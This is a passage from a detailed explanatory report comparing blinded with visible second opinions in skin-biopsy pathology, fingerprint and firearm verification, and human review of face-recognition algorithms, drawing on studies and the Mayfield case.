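Research on skin biopsies isolates the effect of seeing a first answer better than the AI screening trials did. When a growth on the skin looks suspicious, a doctor removes some or all of it, and a pathologist examines thin slices under a microscope. A second pathologist often looks at the same slides. In one American trial, seeing a first diagnosis shifted pathologists' answers towards it, even when their own earlier answer had been correct. But in another study, many of the same researchers found that visible review was as accurate as blinded verification.

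### Five classes, from harmless mole to melanoma

Both studies used melanocytic lesions, which are growths of the skin's pigment-producing cells. The researchers sort diagnoses into five classes by the treatment each diagnosis calls for. For *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (2019), Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues asked 187 pathologists to classify 48 biopsies each, then combined the answers to simulate blinded second opinions. If two pathologists disagreed, the researchers added a third reading and used the majority class, or the middle class if all three differed. The last two columns of the table show how often the result differed from an expert panel's diagnosis.

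| Class | Typical diagnosis | Suggested treatment | Wrong, one reader | Wrong, with second opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ordinary or mildly abnormal mole | None | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| II | Moderately abnormal mole | Remove a margin under 5 mm | 75.3% | 73.0% |
| III | Severely abnormal mole or melanoma in situ | Remove 5 mm to under 1 cm | 59.6% | 57.1% |
| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | Remove at least 1 cm | 57.2% | 52.4% |
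| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | Remove at least 1 cm, consider further tests or drugs | 27.9% | 26.0% |

Second opinions lowered the overall error rate only from 47.9% to 44.8%. The share of diagnoses that were too severe fell from 6.3% to 3.1%, but the share that were too mild stayed at about 42%. A majority vote helps only if most readers are right. For moderately abnormal moles, three readings in four disagreed with the panel, so further opinions usually repeated the mistake. None of these pathologists had seen another's answer, so they missed the same cases only because their errors were correlated.

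"Wrong" here means different from the diagnosis of a panel of three dermatopathologists (specialists in skin pathology) from the research team, who examined each biopsy separately and then agreed on a diagnosis. When the other pathologists disagreed with the panel, they usually chose a milder diagnosis, so they may underrate these lesions or the panel may overrate them. For the most ambiguous lesions, only years of follow-up or perhaps genetic testing could show who is right. This uncertainty matters less when comparing blinded with visible second opinions, because the researchers judge both against the same panel.

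### A trial that showed pathologists a different answer

In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues had 149 dermatopathologists each examine 18 biopsies without any earlier opinion. At least a year later, the dermatopathologists examined the same slides again without being told they were the same, and this time the study randomised whether they saw a first diagnosis. They gave 5,322 diagnoses in all.

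In the second round, the researchers showed each participant another dermatopathologist's diagnosis for some of the cases, chosen at random. These were real diagnoses, but the researchers always chose one that was more severe or less severe than the participant's own first answer. For the remaining cases, they told participants that no earlier diagnosis was available.

Those remaining cases were needed for comparison because pathologists often contradict themselves. *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists in the Setting of a Referral* cites earlier work by Elmore's team in which pathologists who saw the same biopsy twice repeated their first diagnosis only 67% of the time. Many participants in the trial would therefore have changed their answers whatever they saw.

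Participants who saw a more severe diagnosis were 1.52 times as likely to raise their own diagnosis as those who saw none (plausible range 1.34 to 1.73). Participants who saw a less severe diagnosis were 1.38 times as likely to lower theirs (1.19 to 1.59). For example, if 20% of participants would raise their diagnosis without seeing another, about 30% would raise it after seeing a more severe one.

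Seeing another diagnosis also influenced participants whose first answer had been correct. According to The Hospitalist (2022), a more severe diagnosis made participants 1.96 times as likely to change to a more severe answer if their first had been correct, and 1.46 times as likely if it had been wrong. For changes to a less severe answer, the figures were 1.37 and 1.32. The 1.96 is imprecise, with a plausible range from 1.31 to 2.93. The higher ratios for correct answers also don't mean that those answers were easier to change. People probably revise correct answers less often to begin with, so a few extra changes can produce a large ratio.

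Participants had little sense of their own susceptibility. Before the trial, 69% said that a first diagnosis influenced them somewhat, and 31% said not at all. None reported a great influence, according to Healio's *Second opinions often influenced by first diagnosis* (2022). Yet first diagnoses pulled second opinions downward nearly equally in both groups. The upward pull was weaker among those who had denied any influence (1.29 compared with 1.64), but that difference could be due to chance.

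The trial may have underestimated how much a first diagnosis influences a second. AJMC's *Second Opinions Likely Influenced by Initial Dermatopathology Diagnosis* (2022) reports the researchers' concern that some participants kept notes from the first round and relied on them in the second. People may also be more careful when they know they are taking part in a study. On the other hand, Kathleen Kerr, the trial's senior author, suggests in the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis* that the effects were so large because the biopsies were difficult. She adds that difficult cases most need a second opinion.

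### Three opinions, blinded or visible

The trial measured how far a first diagnosis moves the second. Kerr, Longton and colleagues (2022), in *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions*, asked instead whether the final diagnosis is better with or without that influence. They chose 100 biopsies, 20 from each class, and compared three arrangements:

- one dermatopathologist working alone
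- three who each worked without seeing the others' answers
- three in sequence, where the second saw the first diagnosis and the third saw both earlier ones.

With three readers, the final diagnosis was again the one most of them chose or, if all three differed, the middle of their three classes. Single readers matched the panel 65.3% of the time.

| | Three blinded readers | Three readers in sequence |
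|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis matched the panel | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| All three chose the same class | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| All three chose different classes | 9.4% | 4.6% |
| All three chose the same class, among wrong final diagnoses | 19.0% | 29.9% |

Both designs improved on a single reader by four or five percentage points, with a negligible difference between them. They also performed similarly on the 45 most difficult cases and when the researchers merged classes that call for similar treatment. However, visible review made the three readers agree more often, including when they were wrong.

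### Why both results can be true

The first diagnoses shown to participants in the trial were much less reliable than ordinary ones, because each had to differ from the participant's own first answer. Whenever a participant had been right, the diagnosis she later saw was wrong. If participants were right about as often as Kerr and colleagues' single readers, at least 65% of the diagnoses they saw were wrong. In the three-reader study, the second reader saw the first reader's actual diagnosis, which was wrong about 35% of the time.

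The same pull toward the first diagnosis can therefore do harm in one study and have little net effect in the other. A second pathologist who follows an ordinary first diagnosis will sometimes abandon a correct answer, but she will also correct some of her own mistakes. The Bayesian case for showing her the first diagnosis rests on those corrections. The trial gives strong evidence that the pull exists, but its relative risks can't show whether ordinary visible review makes diagnosis more or less accurate.

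Differences between the participants probably don't explain the contrast. Kerr and colleagues took their visible-review readings from a project called REMI, which took place between August 2018 and March 2021, according to The Hospitalist. The trial's data come from the same months, so the two studies probably shared many participants.

The three-reader study is limited because its two designs used different readers. All the blinded readings came from 74 dermatopathologists in an older project. In the visible design, these dermatopathologists gave only the first opinion, and 151 REMI participants gave the second and third. The REMI group had slightly more experience, which might have made them more accurate and more likely to agree even without seeing the earlier opinions. Their experience could therefore have concealed some harm from visible review.

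The study could also have missed a small loss of accuracy. If the later readers had repeated the first diagnosis in a random fifth of the sets of three readings, unanimity would have risen from 50% to 60%, as it did, but accuracy would have fallen by only 0.8 percentage points. The study could not have detected a loss that small, because the plausible range for the blinded design's accuracy is nearly six points wide (66.3% to 72.1%).

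### What a unanimous verdict is worth

Three matching opinions probably reassure patients and doctors. Kerr and colleagues did not publish how often a unanimous verdict is wrong, but their percentages allow a rough calculation. With blinded readers, 30.8% of final diagnoses were wrong, and 19.0% of those errors were unanimous. Out of 1,000 biopsies, about 499 would get a unanimous verdict, and about 59 of those verdicts would be wrong (30.8% × 19.0% of 1,000). The table repeats the calculation for visible review.

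| Per 1,000 biopsies (calculated) | Three blinded readers | Three readers in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 440 | 508 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 59 | 90 |
| Split, final diagnosis right | 252 | 191 |
| Split, final diagnosis wrong | 249 | 211 |
| Share of unanimous verdicts that were wrong | 12% | 15% |

A unanimous verdict was therefore wrong about 12% of the time with blinded readers and 15% with visible review. Visible review led to about 50% more unanimous mistakes, though the error rates differ little because most unanimous verdicts are right in either design. It produced 99 more unanimous verdicts per 1,000 biopsies, and about 31 of these were wrong, an error rate only slightly lower than a single reader's.

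Even so, the later readers don't seem to have copied the first diagnosis indiscriminately. If they had repeated it in a random fifth of cases, about 19% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. The lower figure of 15% suggests they were more willing to go along with a correct diagnosis than a wrong one, although their greater experience could also have contributed.

These rates apply to an unusually difficult set of biopsies. Unanimous verdicts should be wrong less often in an ordinary laboratory, which sees easier cases.

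Laboratories can use disagreements between readers to identify cases that need more work. With blinded readers, 249 of the 308 wrong diagnoses per 1,000 biopsies came with a disagreement that could have prompted further tests or discussion, compared with 211 of 301 under visible review. As in breast screening, copying the first decision hides some mistakes from whoever settles disagreements. However, blinding also gives the laboratory about 100 more disagreements per 1,000 biopsies to investigate, and in half of all blinded disagreements the majority or middle diagnosis was already right.

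Some unanimous mistakes could be serious. Kerr and colleagues had 16 sets of visible readings for one biopsy that the panel classed as a thicker invasive melanoma. Seven ended in a diagnosis of class III or lower, and in two of those all three pathologists chose class III. The suggested treatment for class III removes less skin and includes no further tests for spread. Other mistakes matter little, such as calling a moderately abnormal mole an ordinary one.

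Agreement also made pathologists more confident. Third readers rated their confidence 0.56 points higher, on a six-point scale, when their diagnosis matched both earlier ones than when any of the three differed. The difference is sizeable because nine in ten ratings were 4, 5 or 6. Some extra confidence was justified, since unanimous diagnoses were right far more often than split ones. But a third reader swayed by the earlier diagnoses may treat the match as stronger evidence than it is, as Koehler and Beauregard's students did.

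### Diagnosing first and discussing afterwards

Kerr and colleagues propose that the second pathologist make a diagnosis without seeing the first one, and that the two pathologists discuss the case openly if they disagree. This is a form of reveal after commitment in which a conversation replaces private revision. A conversation may work better, because the radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study rarely changed their answers after committing to them. Neither skin study tested the proposal, and it would not help when both pathologists make the same mistake.

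It would also take time. The published rates of agreement among three blinded readers imply that any two would choose different classes in about 37% of these difficult cases, and each of those cases would need a discussion.

Kerr and colleagues asked the 151 REMI participants when they would read the first diagnosis if consulted on a case. Most (77%) said they would look at the slides first but read the diagnosis before finalising their own. Another 11% would read it before looking at the slides, and 11% only after finalising their own. For the majority, the main change under the proposal would be to write down a diagnosis before opening the first report. Many might still object, as 85% preferred to receive the first diagnosis.

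Ruifeng Guo, a pathologist at the Mayo Clinic, told The Hospitalist that the first report may contain critical information, and that pathologists should decide case by case whether to read it. That is a good reason to give the second pathologist the patient's history and test results, which a laboratory could pass on without the diagnosis. Elmore accepts that the second pathologist may eventually read the report, but wants the pathologist to examine the biopsy without it "at least initially".

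The College of American Pathologists' *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* (2026), a teaching presentation on its updated guideline, strongly recommends that laboratories set up procedures for case review. It describes the ideal reviewer as "independent", with at least as much expertise as the first pathologist, and advises completing the review before the diagnosis becomes final. It does not specify whether the reviewer should know the first pathologist's conclusion.

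## Verification of fingerprint and firearm comparisons

In most crime laboratories, the second examiner knows the first one's conclusion before checking it. If both accept a false match, an innocent person may go to jail. Studies suggest that seeing a colleague's conclusion makes the second examiner more likely to agree with it, but they do not show how many errors go undetected when the second examiner knows the first conclusion and how many when the second examiner does not.

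### How examiners compare and verify fingerprints

A latent print, the kind found at a crime scene, is often smudged and usually records only part of a finger. Examiners compare it with a known print, taken from a person's finger under controlled conditions. They look at the overall flow of the ridges, the points where a ridge ends or splits in two (minutiae), and sometimes finer details such as pores.

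Fingerprint examiners use a method called ACE-V, for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), by the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General, describes how the FBI applies it. An examiner first studies the latent print by itself, records what she sees and decides whether it has enough detail to use. She then compares it ridge by ridge with a known print. She may conclude that the same finger made both prints (identification), that different fingers made them (exclusion), or that she cannot tell (inconclusive). The FBI requires no minimum number of matching features, so she must judge how much agreement is enough. For verification, a second examiner repeats the process.

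Forensic laboratories call visible review "open" or "non-blind" verification. In open verification at the FBI, the verifier receives the first examiner's notes along with unmarked photographs of both prints, so he knows the conclusion and which finger to look at. In blinded verification, he gets only unmarked photographs. The FBI also withholds screen images from its fingerprint database, because they would reveal that a computer search had suggested the person whose print is being compared.

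Hiding the first examiner's paperwork does little to blind the second examiner if the request itself reveals the conclusion. The FBI's standard procedure requires a second examiner only for identifications, so an examiner asked to verify a comparison can guess that a colleague called it a match. The FBI therefore also sends some exclusions and inconclusive results for blinded verification. Examiners told the Inspector General's staff that they could not guess the first conclusion in these cases.

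### The Brandon Mayfield case

The FBI introduced blinded verification after it misidentified a fingerprint in 2004. Bombs on commuter trains in Madrid had killed almost 200 people, and Spanish police found a latent print on a plastic bag of detonators. An FBI supervisor named Green searched for a match in a database of prints from tens of millions of people. One of the candidates was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, whose prints were on file partly because he had served in the military.

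According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, Green identified Mayfield on 19 March, and the FBI began watching him around the clock. It arrested him on 6 May. On 19 May the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI withdrew its identification, and Mayfield was released the next day after two weeks in custody.

Three other examiners endorsed the match, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*. John Massey, a retired FBI examiner working on contract, was the formal verifier and knew that Green had made an identification. Michael Wieners, the unit chief, then reviewed the result and agreed. Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed expert, also agreed after the arrest.

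The two men's fingerprints were unusually similar, with as many as ten minutiae in roughly the same positions. Fingerprint database searches, like face recognition searches, return the closest lookalikes on file, and an examiner is most likely to mistake one of these for the source. Ken Smith, who had spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints about examiners, told the Inspector General's staff that he had seen 25 to 30 false identifications, all but one of which began with a computer search.

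Green also let Mayfield's print change how he read the latent print. Before seeing Mayfield's, he had marked seven minutiae for the database search. Afterwards he changed the type or position of five to fit Mayfield's print better, and Daoud's prints later showed that four of those five had been right originally. He also counted five matching features that do not exist on Daoud's finger.

The error came from anchoring on the known print, not on a colleague's answer, so a blinded verifier who sees the same known print could make it too. The FBI now tries to prevent it by having examiners document their analysis of the latent print before they look at any known print.

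### Whether visible review contributed to the error

Opinions differ on whether Massey would have caught the mistake if he had not known Green's conclusion. After the error, the FBI convened a panel of seven fingerprint experts. The panel said that knowledge of Green's conclusion had "tainted" the later examinations, and it recommended blinded verification.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found too little evidence to blame the verification procedure. Massey declined to be interviewed because Mayfield was suing him, and he had left no record of his reasoning. Colleagues said he would not let another examiner's opinion influence him, and he had insisted on seeing the original inked prints before deciding. Wieners admitted that his respect for Green and Massey had biased him, but he was not a formal verifier and had not done a full examination.

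The Inspector General also gave weight to Moses's agreement with the FBI's identification, because he did not work for the FBI and had no reason to fear contradicting it. That rules out pressure from colleagues, but his review was not blinded. He knew what the FBI had concluded, and he later described the moment when "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His mistake therefore doesn't show that a blinded examiner would have made it too.

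The case shows that reviewers who know the first decision can still disagree with it. The Spanish examiners also knew the FBI's conclusion, because Green had sent them enlarged images with his matching points marked. On 13 April they reported that they did not agree. Two days later, laboratory staff told the FBI's Counterterrorism Division that they were "absolutely confident" in the identification, although they had not found out why the Spanish disagreed or asked a new examiner to look.

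Disagreement was rare within the FBI. Wieners, who became unit chief in 2001, had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier, although his unit had completed thousands of identifications. Examiners may have been careful because they knew someone would check their work, or verifiers may have deferred to them. Some disagreements may also have gone unrecorded. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, a supervisor could at the time choose another verifier without documenting the first verifier's refusal to confirm a match.

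By 2011, FBI supervisors were choosing the verifiers, and every examiner interviewed could recall at least a few disagreements. The FBI had also begun requiring blinded verification when a case produced only one conclusion about one latent print, as the Mayfield case had. If that conclusion was an identification, it went through both blinded verification and a review by an examiner who could see the first conclusion.

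### How often separate examiners repeat a mistake

Researchers can estimate what blinded verification would catch by giving the same prints to many examiners and comparing their answers. Ulery and colleagues published a large test of this kind in 2011. Examiners made false positive errors, matching prints from different people, at a rate of 0.1%, and only five examiners made any. Examiners made false negative errors, excluding prints from the same finger, at a rate of 7.5%, and 85% of them made at least one.

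The researchers compared different examiners' answers to the same pairs and found that a second, separate examination would have detected every false positive and most of the false negatives. The team's follow-up study, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, estimated that a second examiner would contradict 81% of the false negatives.

The first examiner would wrongly exclude about 75 of 1,000 pairs from the same finger, and a second examiner would repeat about 14 of those mistakes. If the examiners' errors were independent, the second would repeat about six. The errors are correlated because some prints are harder for everyone.

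These results show only that a separate second examination catches many errors, though they are often cited in support of blinded verification. None of the examiners saw a first conclusion, so the test cannot show whether visible review would have caught fewer. The second examinations caught every false positive, but there were only a handful. Mayfield's print misled four examiners, and a test with more such close non-matches might have produced some repeated false matches.

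The test also suggests that deciding which conclusions to verify may matter as much as blinding the verifier. A laboratory that verifies only identifications will not catch false exclusions, which were by far the more common error. Laboratories still have good reason to prioritize identifications, since a false match can send an innocent person to prison. But a false exclusion can divert suspicion from a guilty person, and checking more exclusions might uncover more errors than blinding the existing checks.

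### Examiners who see an earlier opinion

In 2009, Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim tested whether an earlier opinion influences fingerprint examiners at the verification stage. They showed examiners conclusions that supposedly came from another examiner or from an internationally recognised expert. Stevenage and Pitfield (2016) report in *Fact or friction* that examiners' answers shifted towards these opinions. The influence made examiners more likely to answer "inconclusive", but did not necessarily produce false matches or false exclusions.

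A verifier's "inconclusive" answer can be helpful or harmful, depending on the first examiner's conclusion. If the first examiner has made a false match, a verifier who answers "inconclusive" prevents a serious error, even though she has not found the right answer. If the first examiner has wrongly excluded the true source, a verifier who would otherwise have identified it may answer "inconclusive" instead, and the police may lose a suspect. The experiment gives good reason to believe that seeing an earlier opinion influences verifiers, but not that it leads them to make false matches.

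Langenburg ran a small pilot study in which six experts knew that a colleague would verify their work. The experts made two false positive errors and six false negative errors. Verifiers who could see the first conclusions corrected both false positives but none of the false negatives.

Reviewers in the pilot corrected none of six false negatives, while separate examiners in the larger test would have contradicted about four in five. This makes visible review look poor, but the two studies used different prints, and the six errors may have involved a few especially hard pairs. The pilot is also evidence that visible review can catch false matches, the error that laboratories most want to prevent.

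Examiners may also defer to the computer's ranking of candidate prints. Stevenage and Pitfield describe an experiment in which experts made more false identifications of prints near the top of a database's candidate list, even when the right print was further down. A laboratory that hides the first examiner's conclusion but shows the verifier the computer's ranking therefore removes only one source of influence.

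Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had earlier judged to be a match, but said they were the prints wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. Four experts changed their answer, with three now saying the prints did not match and one saying there was too little evidence to decide. The sample was tiny and the suggestion was far stronger than a colleague's routine signature, but the experts did not know they were being tested. They also erred by rejecting a match, whereas the usual concern about visible review is that verifiers will accept a wrong one.

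### Disagreement in firearm cases

Firearm examiners compare the scratches and dents that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. A European study by Mattijssen and colleagues (2020) compared blinded and visible review of these examinations in real cases, which the fingerprint studies did not do. A summary from the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services gives the main results.

| | Blinded | First conclusion visible |
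|---|---|---|
| Examiners disagreed about the strength of the evidence | 42.3% | 12.5% |
| Odds of disagreement (calculated) | 0.73 | 0.14 |

Disagreements were about 3.4 times as frequent under blinded verification, and the odds of disagreement were about five times as high. The examiners judged how strongly the marks supported a conclusion, so in some disagreements they may have differed only in degree, without one finding a match and the other ruling it out.

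The odds that an examiner's proposed conclusion became the final one were about 2.5 times as high for higher-status examiners as for lower-status ones. Scurich and Albright (2026) add in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* that blinding made more difference when the first examiner had the higher status, for example because only that person could testify in court. This pattern suggests deference, although junior examiners might also have good reason to trust an experienced colleague.

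### Why more disagreement does not prove more accuracy

Nobody knew for certain which guns had fired the bullets in these cases, so Mattijssen and colleagues could not count correct answers. Blinding produced about 30 more disagreements per 100 comparisons. Some of these will have exposed a mistake by the first examiner, while others will have come from a mistake by the second examiner that seeing the correct first decision would have prevented.

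Suppose that one of the two examiners is right in each of those 30 cases, and that each is right equally often. If the second examiner sees the first conclusion and accepts it, the laboratory reports the right answer in 15 cases. If she is blinded and the two then discuss each case, settling on the right answer 70% of the time, the laboratory reports 21 correct answers, a gain of six. But if the senior examiner always prevails, and seniority is unrelated to accuracy, the laboratory still reports only 15 correct answers and spends more time doing so.

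The benefit of blinding depends on how well disputes are settled, as with arbitration in breast screening, so the influence of status on final conclusions matters as much as the rise in disagreement.

The study suggests how much visible review inflates agreement. Examiners agreed in 87.5% of comparisons when the first conclusion was visible and in 57.7% when it was hidden. If the cases were otherwise similar, about a third of the agreement under visible review came from seeing the first answer. Jurors would be wrong to treat agreement under visible review as two separate opinions, whichever design is more accurate.

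### What blinding could do for false firearm matches

Scurich and Albright argue that visible review is "worse than ineffective" because it creates a false impression of corroboration. They cite a 2023 proficiency test in which none of the questioned bullets came from the same gun as the known bullet. About 19% of answers were false matches, not counting answers for one bullet that was easy to eliminate. One participant who made this error said that a colleague had seen his conclusion and then verified it.

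These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many false matches blinded verification would have caught. If a second examiner had the same one-in-five chance of declaring a false match, she would repeat about a fifth of the first examiner's false matches and dispute the rest, often by answering "inconclusive". Blinded verification would then catch most of these errors, whereas the fingerprint test suggested that it would catch every false match.

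The true rate of repetition could be higher. Some test sets contained poorly marked bullets, so two examiners given the same set would face the same difficulty. Some participants also assumed that at least one bullet must match. Hiding a colleague's conclusion would not remove that assumption. It also would not help in casework if the police had already told both examiners which gun they suspected.

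In the *Scientific American* opinion article *Firearm Forensics Is Still Troubled by Systemic Failure*, Scurich describes how three examiners at Rhode Island's state crime laboratory matched cartridge cases that could not have come from the same gun. Scurich says visible review made matters worse because the later examiners knew that a colleague had declared a match. But one examiner looked at the items twice and made the same mistake both times, so blinding might not have been enough. Scurich also recommends that examiners record a cartridge case's basic features before comparing it with anything, much as the FBI now requires for latent prints.

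### The cost of blinding and the case for visible review

Blinded verification takes more work. The FBI first considered hiding the real pair among decoy prints, but Wieners told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that finding suitable decoys was difficult and slow. The FBI instead limited blinding to the cases it considered riskiest. The Houston laboratory described in *Blind testing in firearms* uses it even more sparingly. Managers select about one firearm case a month for blinding, and in a typical case the second examiner sees the first conclusion.

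*A Case Impact and Operational Cost Analysis of Blind Verifications* (Wortman, 2018) describes a six-month period in which the fingerprint branch of the US Army's criminal investigation laboratory used blinded verification for every comparison in live casework. Verifiers received only the latent and known prints. They did not know the first conclusion, whether a database search had produced the known print, or whether it belonged to a victim or someone else in the case, but they could ask for relevant details, such as the surface on which the latent print had been found.

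The laboratory recorded how often the two examiners disagreed, how long verification took, and how blinding affected relations between colleagues. Wortman's conference abstract gives no figures for any of these, but he argues for measuring them because laboratories need to know which cases benefit enough to justify the time. Counting disagreements and hours would not show whether the final reports were more accurate, since the true source of a print in casework is usually unknown.

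Some forensic scientists also object to equating bias with error. Suchma (2011), writing from the FBI laboratory in *The Scientific Process of Blind Verification*, points out that bias does not directly imply a mistake. She asks whether the new procedures have improved results, which is a fair question about any costly reform.

Visible review lets the second examiner question the first one's reasoning. In the Mayfield case, a verifier with Green's original marks could have noticed that Green had changed five of his seven minutiae after seeing Mayfield's print. A blinded verifier would not have had that evidence. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General thought there was a strong possibility that fuller notes would have helped Green and Massey notice more of the differences between the prints.

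Showing the second examiner the first decision only after they have recorded their own could give laboratories the benefits of both designs. The Army laboratory did something similar, since its two examiners compared conclusions after the blinded verification and followed a set procedure for resolving disagreements. At the FBI, examiners who disagree exchange notes and try to reach agreement before involving managers.

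Discussion can reintroduce deference between examiners, as it can on screening panels. The Inspector General warned in 2006 that a verifier might be "talked into" agreeing, and recommended that the FBI consider giving disputed cases to new examiners. The FBI kept its discussions, but it now documents them and requires blinded verification of any identification reached after a dispute. This protects against false matches that one examiner has talked the other into, but the FBI does not require blinded verification of every disputed exclusion.

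### The missing comparison

Little evidence directly compares blinded verification with visible review. The Organization of Scientific Area Committees (OSAC), which develops forensic standards in the United States, recommends blinded verification of fingerprint comparisons in several circumstances, but its *Blind Verifications in Friction Ridge Examinations* (2025) acknowledges that it has no data to support them. It is "unclear" whether blinded verification is more accurate than visible review, and no complete, well-designed study of their relative costs and benefits has been published. OSAC mentions one attempt, by Grilli, Heinrich and Black in 2021, but says it is unpublished and does not answer all the questions.

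Newer research has improved other parts of the evidence. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) tested examiners on prints found through FBI database searches, the kind that led Green to Mayfield. In *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, To and Cuellar (2026) report that 156 examiners each received 100 pairs. Such a test can measure how often examiners repeat one another's mistakes, but not how seeing a colleague's conclusion affects an examiner. For firearm comparisons, Scurich and Albright reject visible review outright but call for more research on how well any form of verification works.

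A decisive study would be difficult because false matches are rare. At the 0.1% rate in Ulery and colleagues' test, 10,000 comparisons of prints from different people would produce only about ten false matches. Researchers could instead use prints whose source they know, plant false first conclusions among correct ones, and randomly assign verifiers to see or not see those conclusions. They would need to keep most of the conclusions correct, as in ordinary casework, to avoid the limitation of the skin biopsy trial, in which the first diagnoses were unusually unreliable.

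## Face identification: combining separate judgments or reviewing the algorithm's answer

Researchers who test face identification know who is in each photograph, so they can count correct answers, which was not possible in the firearm study of real cases. In the usual task, face matching, someone looks at two photographs of unfamiliar faces and decides whether they show the same person. Border officers do this with passports, and forensic examiners do it with images of suspects. The average person gets 10–30% of pairs wrong in standard tests, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024).

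Algorithms can do the same task, and organisations often pair them with a person. In one arrangement, the person and the algorithm judge the photographs separately, as in blinded verification, and a formula combines their answers. In the other, the person sees the algorithm's answer and decides whether to accept it, which is visible review. Combining separate answers is often more accurate than relying on either the person or the algorithm alone. People who review an algorithm's answer are usually more accurate than they would be unaided, but less accurate than the algorithm alone.

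### Averaging separate ratings

In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave 20 difficult pairs of photographs to 184 people. The 57 forensic facial examiners in the group had three months and could use their laboratories' tools. Everyone rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). Four algorithms, developed between 2015 and 2017, computed a similarity score for each pair.

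The researchers measured accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of same-person pairs a judge accepts against the share of different-person pairs the judge wrongly accepts, at every cut-off. The AUC is the chance that a random same-person pair gets a higher rating than a random different-person pair, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The test had 12 same-person and 8 different-person pairs, which makes 96 comparisons, so the best algorithm's AUC of 0.96 corresponds to 92 correct ones.

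| Who judged | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.68 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| Super-recognisers (people with exceptional natural ability) | 0.83 |
| Facial reviewers (trained for quicker comparisons) | 0.87 |
| Facial examiners | 0.93 |
| Best algorithm, from 2017 | 0.96 |
| One facial examiner averaged with that algorithm | 1.00 |

To combine a person with an algorithm, Phillips and colleagues stretched the algorithm's scores to fit the range of human ratings and then averaged the two numbers for each pair. Here is an invented example with four pairs:

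| Pair | Truth | Examiner | Algorithm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Same | +3 | 0 | +1.5 |
| B | Same | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| C | Different | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| D | Different | −3 | +1 | −1 |

The examiner wrongly rates B below C, and the algorithm wrongly rates A below D, so each has an AUC of 0.75. Averaging their ratings ranks both same-person pairs above both different-person pairs, which gives an AUC of 1. This works here because each one's errors are small where the other is correct by a wide margin. If both had answered only "same" or "different", they would have tied on B.

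In the real test, averaging one examiner's judgments with the best algorithm's gave a median AUC of 1, which was better than averaging two examiners' judgments. Without an algorithm, it took four examiners or three super-recognisers to reach that median. The algorithm's own accuracy does not fully explain the advantage. Two of the older algorithms had AUCs of about 0.76 and 0.85, well below a typical examiner's 0.93, yet adding either of them to an examiner helped as much as adding a second examiner. This suggests that a person's errors are less correlated with an algorithm's than with another person's. But a separate judgment was not enough by itself, since the 2015 algorithm, which was about as accurate as a student, added nothing to an examiner's judgment.

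The combination may still make errors despite a median AUC of 1 on 20 pairs. The AUC also doesn't set the threshold between "same" and "different", which someone must choose before using an average to decide a case.

### The mistakes that current algorithms make

Algorithms have improved greatly since 2017. On good-quality photographs, current ones can miss fewer than 1% of genuine matches while falsely matching fewer than one in a million pairs of different people, according to *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026). These rates are not comparable with the 2018 results, because the 2018 researchers deliberately chose pairs that people and earlier algorithms had got wrong. Current algorithms do worse on poor images, and their accuracy varies between demographic groups.

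Edakoth and colleagues tested whether people could catch the false matches that remain. They used four commercial algorithms to compare photographs of 2,087 people, making nearly nine million comparisons in all, and selected pairs of lookalikes that would pass as matches at various security settings. 801 untrained people judged some of these pairs, mixed with some genuine matches, without seeing any algorithm's answer.

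Blinded reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the lookalikes that passed only at looser settings and 21% of those that passed even the strictest setting, so they still caught about four in five of the hardest false matches. Stricter settings produce fewer false matches, but the ones that remain are also harder for people to catch, as with the close lookalike that a fingerprint database returned in the Mayfield case.

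The reviewers also rejected a third of the genuine pairs. If 10 in every 10,000 matches were false, reviewers with these error rates would catch 8 of the 10 but dispute about 3,300 genuine matches. The real number of disputes should be much lower, because the researchers used the genuine pairs with the lowest similarity scores. Reviewers may also have answered "different" more often because three-quarters of the pairs showed different people. But as in breast screening, false alarms would probably still far outnumber the errors caught.

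### How a label changes the answer

Reviewers often know what the algorithm decided. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) studied how this knowledge affects them. They recruited 376 volunteers and excluded 33 who misjudged pairs of famous faces. The volunteers rated 12 pairs of strangers on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain these are different people" to "absolutely certain this is the same person".

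A control group saw only the pairs of faces. The other volunteers also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers said came from either a computer or another human. The researchers had actually assigned the labels themselves, giving each pair the right label for about half of these volunteers and the wrong one for the rest.

The researchers analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates two ways a viewer's answers can change. Each pair of faces gives the viewer some impression of similarity. Same-person pairs give a stronger impression on average, but the ranges overlap because some strangers look alike and the same face can look different in two photographs. The viewer answers "same" when the impression exceeds a personal cut-off, called the decision criterion.

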